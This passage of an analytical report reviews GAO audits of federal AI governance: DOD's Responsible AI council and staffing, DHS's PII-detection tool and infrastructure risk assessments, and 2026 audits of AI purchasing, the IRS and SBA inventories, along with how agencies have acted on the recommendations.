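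GAO's findings about DOD's central AI office, the CDAO, are stronger because they don't depend on the sample. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across DOD did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it must meet, so GAO warned that it could lapse again.

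The CDAO's Responsible AI division had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). A 2023 memo had authorized all 10, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring that followed the August 2025 move, according to Bot Mutiny.

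GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the council and address the division's workforce needs. DOD agreed with both recommendations by email, and both were open as of October 24, 2026. The charter should be easy to write, but DOD's agreement on staffing is less convincing, given what CDAO officials had said about the vacancies.

DOD's priorities also changed during the audit. Its January 2026 AI strategy put speed first and called for an "AI first" fighting force. GAO wrote that, under this strategy, Responsible AI means using models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. Even if DOD staffs the division and charters the council, its program could therefore differ considerably from the one it designed in 2022.

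GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing DOD to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI issues. According to Bot Mutiny, these recommendations concern collaboration and the workforce, and were still open in May 2026. They correspond to Recommendation 7 from 2022, on roles and responsibilities, and to the workforce recommendations of December 2023.

Since DOD has already accepted most of what GAO asked for, a law would be useful mainly for setting a deadline the department couldn't move. Even a legal deadline might not be enough, since OMB missed the one in the AI in Government Act by more than two years. The annual defense authorization bill would be a natural place for the requirement, because all four of GAO's DOD audits began with provisions in committee reports on those bills. It is unclear whether Congress has taken up the suggestion, which was about seven weeks old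 in early December 2026.

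## Recommendations to Homeland Security and newer civilian audits

GAO included DHS in its December 2023 audit and examined AI work led by the department in two other reports, published in February and December 2024. DHS carried out all eight recommendations from the first report within about a year, but it has put off the only recommendation from the second by two years.

### A cybersecurity tool and GAO's framework

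For the February 2024 report, GAO used a standard of its own alongside the usual orders and guidance. This was the AI accountability framework, which GAO published in June 2021 after a literature review, interviews and a forum of experts from government, industry and nonprofits. It has four principles:

- Governance covers goals, responsibilities and the processes for overseeing an AI system.
- Data covers the quality and reliability of the information used to build and run it, and how well that information represents the real cases.
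- Performance concerns whether the results serve the program's objectives.
- Monitoring concerns whether the system stays reliable and relevant over time.

Under each principle, GAO lists practices for agencies, with questions to ask and procedures for auditors.

GAO applied the framework to Automated PII Detection, a tool run by DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Companies and governments share reports of cyber threats through a CISA service, and some reports include names or email addresses that have nothing to do with the threat. The tool flags possible personally identifiable information (PII) so that an analyst can remove it. Staff originally checked every flagged report, but the volume became too great. CISA then limited review to reports with more than one type of personal information, which makes the tool's accuracy more important.

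GAO chose 11 practices that covered all four principles and suited the tool. It rated each on a five-step scale, from fully implemented to not implemented, based on the evidence CISA supplied. For the practice on clear goals, for example, GAO looked partly at whether CISA consistently measured its progress. Fast sharing was one of CISA's goals, but CISA measured only accuracy and not speed. GAO therefore rated the practice "mostly implemented".

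CISA had fully implemented four practices and partly implemented five. It had not implemented the two data practices. Officials could not document what data the developers had used to build the tool, though they thought the data may have included invented names and Social Security numbers. The staff involved had left, and CISA keeps such records for only three years.

A senior DHS official objected that existing rules did not require so much documentation and that the tool was older than federal guidance on AI. This defense is reasonable for the original work from 2015 but less convincing for later versions, since CISA was still updating the tool in May 2022 and DHS's 2020 AI strategy called for continual checks on performance.

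Seven of the eight recommendations address the seven practices that CISA had not fully implemented. The eighth concerns DHS's AI inventory, which listed two cybersecurity uses for 2022. CISA staff told GAO that one of them, a model for scoring threat reports, was not AI. DHS's technology office had included it because it met the broad definition in EO 13960. The disagreement seems to have been partly about the definition, but GAO treated the entry as an error and recommended that DHS verify what its components submit.

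DHS agreed with all eight recommendations. A November 2025 copy of the report's page shows that GAO marked them all "Closed – Implemented" for actions taken between September 2024 and January 2025. CISA now has a dashboard, which analysts review monthly, showing how many items the tool detects, how often it is wrong and how long processing takes. CISA also has written procedures for testing and monitoring the tool. GAO may have taken a while to accept some of this evidence, because a May 2025 GAO letter still listed AI for cybersecurity among the subjects on which it had recommended action by DHS.

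GAO's closure of the recommendation on data sources is the least convincing. GAO asked CISA to document the data used to develop the tool. According to GAO's closing comment, the new document describes how outside partners send threat reports to CISA. Those reports are the data the tool processes in operation. If the development records are gone, CISA may have been unable to provide anything better.

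DHS probably moved quickly because the work was narrow. CISA controlled the tool, GAO had identified the missing documents, and nearly all the tasks fell to one part of CISA. The inventory is harder to fix. GAO accepted DHS's October 2024 procedure for checking entries, under which each component has an inventory manager, but the December 2023 recommendation to correct the inventory itself was still open in April 2026.

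### Missing steps in infrastructure risk assessments

EO 14110 required nine federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in the critical infrastructure they help protect, such as water and energy systems. The first assessments were due within 90 days, in January 2024, and new ones were due every year after that. The agencies sent DHS 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector.

GAO compared the assessments with six steps drawn from federal guidance. The table gives GAO's count of how many assessments completed each step.

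| Step | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match those measures to specific risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The main gap was that only one assessment estimated likelihood, though most described threats, weaknesses and possible damage. Risk depends on both likelihood and damage, so no agency could determine the level of risk. Without that, an agency has little basis for deciding which risks to address first, and GAO found that this contributed to the failure to match protective measures to risks.

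Agencies blamed the short deadline and a lack of data. CISA officials said the technology was too new to have much of a historical record. That makes precise probabilities hard to calculate, but agencies could still have ranked risks roughly. The template DHS gave them also contributed to the problem, because it did not cover likelihood, the level of risk or which measures addressed which risks. CISA improved the template in August 2024, adding percentages or rankings for risks, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk.

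GAO made one recommendation, that DHS quickly update its guidance and template to fill the gaps and share both with all nine agencies. CISA had not told GAO whether it would share its planned update beyond the sectors it leads. DHS agreed with the recommendation and expected to finish by March 31, 2025.

In a May 2026 copy of its page, GAO still marked the recommendation "Open", with a new target of March 31, 2027. DHS explained that an executive order of March 21, 2025, had paused work under the government's 2024 policy on critical infrastructure while officials reviewed the policy. DHS didn't expect final guidance from that review until June 2026 and said it would need more time after that.

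The pause cannot explain the whole delay, because it began only ten days before DHS's original deadline, when the update should have been nearly ready. The end of EO 14110 in January 2025 may have mattered more, since the order had created the yearly assessments and the second round was due that month. The agencies still have a general duty under a 2021 law to assess risks to their sectors, so a better template would be useful even without the order.

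### AI in DHS's backlog

In its priority letter of July 20, 2026, GAO counted 507 open recommendations to DHS in public reports, 39 of them priorities. GAO's 2026 pages list five AI recommendations to the department as open, about 1 percent of that total: the three from December 2023, the one on infrastructure, and one on purchasing from April 2026.

Probably none of the 39 priorities concerns AI. GAO did not list them individually in the letter. It highlighted disaster aid, information technology and cybersecurity, and immigration and border security, and none of its examples involves AI. In the May 2025 letter, GAO described its recommendations on AI for cybersecurity as additional to the priorities. Since then, DHS has implemented five priority recommendations, and GAO has closed two as no longer valid and added seven. One of the seven could concern AI, but GAO's 2026 entries on infrastructure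 and purchasing have no priority label.

DHS's overall five-year implementation rate for GAO recommendations is 86 percent, compared with 77 percent government-wide. It may therefore still implement an AI recommendation that it has left open for two or three years.

### Three audits from 2026

GAO published three more civilian AI audits between March and May 2026, with 13 recommendations. The agencies agreed with all 13, and all 13 were open in the latest copies of GAO's pages, which date from April to July 2026. The agencies' 180-day statements were not due until between September 20 and October 31. Too little time has passed to judge the agencies' responses from the recommendations' open status.

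GAO's April audit, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), examined 13 AI acquisitions: four each at DOD and DHS, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration. It reviewed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between 2018 and early 2025. GAO did not choose a representative sample, so the cases illustrate the problems but do not show how common they are.

Officials said they had difficulty finding technical experts to evaluate vendors' proposals and understanding what AI would cost. In April 2025, OMB had told agencies to share what they learned from AI purchases, including through an online repository built by the General Services Administration. None of the four agencies, including the General Services Administration, was systematically collecting such lessons, because none had a policy requiring it.

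GAO made one recommendation to each agency, which was to require officials to collect lessons, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to the repository. The recommendation is modest given the problems officials described. Shared clauses on data rights or testing could help purchasing offices avoid repeating each other's mistakes, but they won't fix the shortage of experts.

A shortage of skilled staff is also the main concern in the March audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS had 126 active AI use cases in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, although 77 were still in development. It uses AI to help select tax returns for audit and answer taxpayers' questions, among other things.

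The IRS planned to use more AI while losing many of the people who could build and maintain it. Its research and analytics group told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full or part time. The agency's chief information officer said the IRS lost about 40 percent of its information technology staff in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). Officials had not worked out which skills the remaining AI projects needed.

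The IRS inventory had gaps too. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the AI would benefit the agency, and the IRS left out several AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases. Several groups oversaw individual projects, but none managed AI spending across the agency.

GAO's eight recommendations cover these problems:

- The first asks the IRS to identify the skills it needs and plan how to fill the gaps.
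- Four concern the inventory, including better checks on entries and a search for every existing contract that involves AI.
- The last three ask for more coordination between business units, a stated link between each use and the agency's goals, and measures of results.

The skills plan is probably the most urgent, because the other seven also need staff to carry them out.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventory for 2021 through 2024, according to GAO's May 2026 report, *AI in Small Business Contracting*. Officials said they had believed there was nothing to report for the first three years, but SBA had adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programs. The chief information officer's office had not asked the rest of the agency what AI it was using.

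In 2024, SBA compiled an internal list of 21 AI uses and announced on its website that it would publish an inventory by December. It never did, and officials could not tell GAO why because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented their decisions. In March 2025, SBA paused all its AI uses for review.

FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reported that SBA finally published an inventory on March 12, 2026, having missed a late-January deadline. It listed seven uses, all early pilots or preparations for pilots. GAO recommended that SBA adopt policies and procedures for its inventories, assign responsibility for them and record its key decisions. Without these changes, the agency could easily miss another year, because publishing one inventory does not fix the staff turnover and missing records that prevented the earlier ones.

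On the day GAO released this report, Representative Hillary Scholten, who had helped request the audit, introduced the *Small Business Administration Artificial Intelligence Adoption Reporting Act of 2026*. Her bill would require SBA to carry out GAO's recommendation and send Congress a plan within 45 days of enactment. In June the House passed a different bill, which would require SBA to report to Congress on its AI use every year, according to FedScoop's *House passes bill to force SBA's hand on AI reporting*. As FedScoop described it, the second bill would not require the internal procedures GAO wanted.

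### Which recommendations are easier to verify

In most of its December 2023 recommendations, GAO asked agencies to correct their inventories or to plan how they would comply with existing rules. In its newer ones, it more often asks for procedures that specify, for example, who checks an inventory entry or what officials must record after a purchase. GAO can verify a procedure or a plan fairly easily by checking that the document has the required parts. DHS's risk template is perhaps the simplest case, because GAO only has to check whether it covers likelihood and the level of risk.

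GAO can spot an empty field in an AI inventory, but it needs outside information to know whether the inventory is complete. For example, it learned about the IRS's criminal investigation tools from officials. The public has even less information, since 65 of the 126 IRS uses were sensitive or research projects exempt from public reporting. Although it is newer, the recommendation that the IRS find all its existing AI contracts is hard to verify for the same reason.

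A recommendation can be easy to verify but hard to carry out, as the ten unfinished compliance plans from 2023 show. A written procedure also doesn't prove that anyone follows it. An agency could satisfy GAO on purchasing by changing its policy, even if officials then submitted nothing useful to the repository. GAO could learn more by counting the submissions and asking whether other agencies had used them. At CISA, the monthly figures on false detections offer a similar check on whether the tool is working. SBA has missed the deadline for its yearly inventory before, and anyone will be able to check whether it publishes the next one on time.
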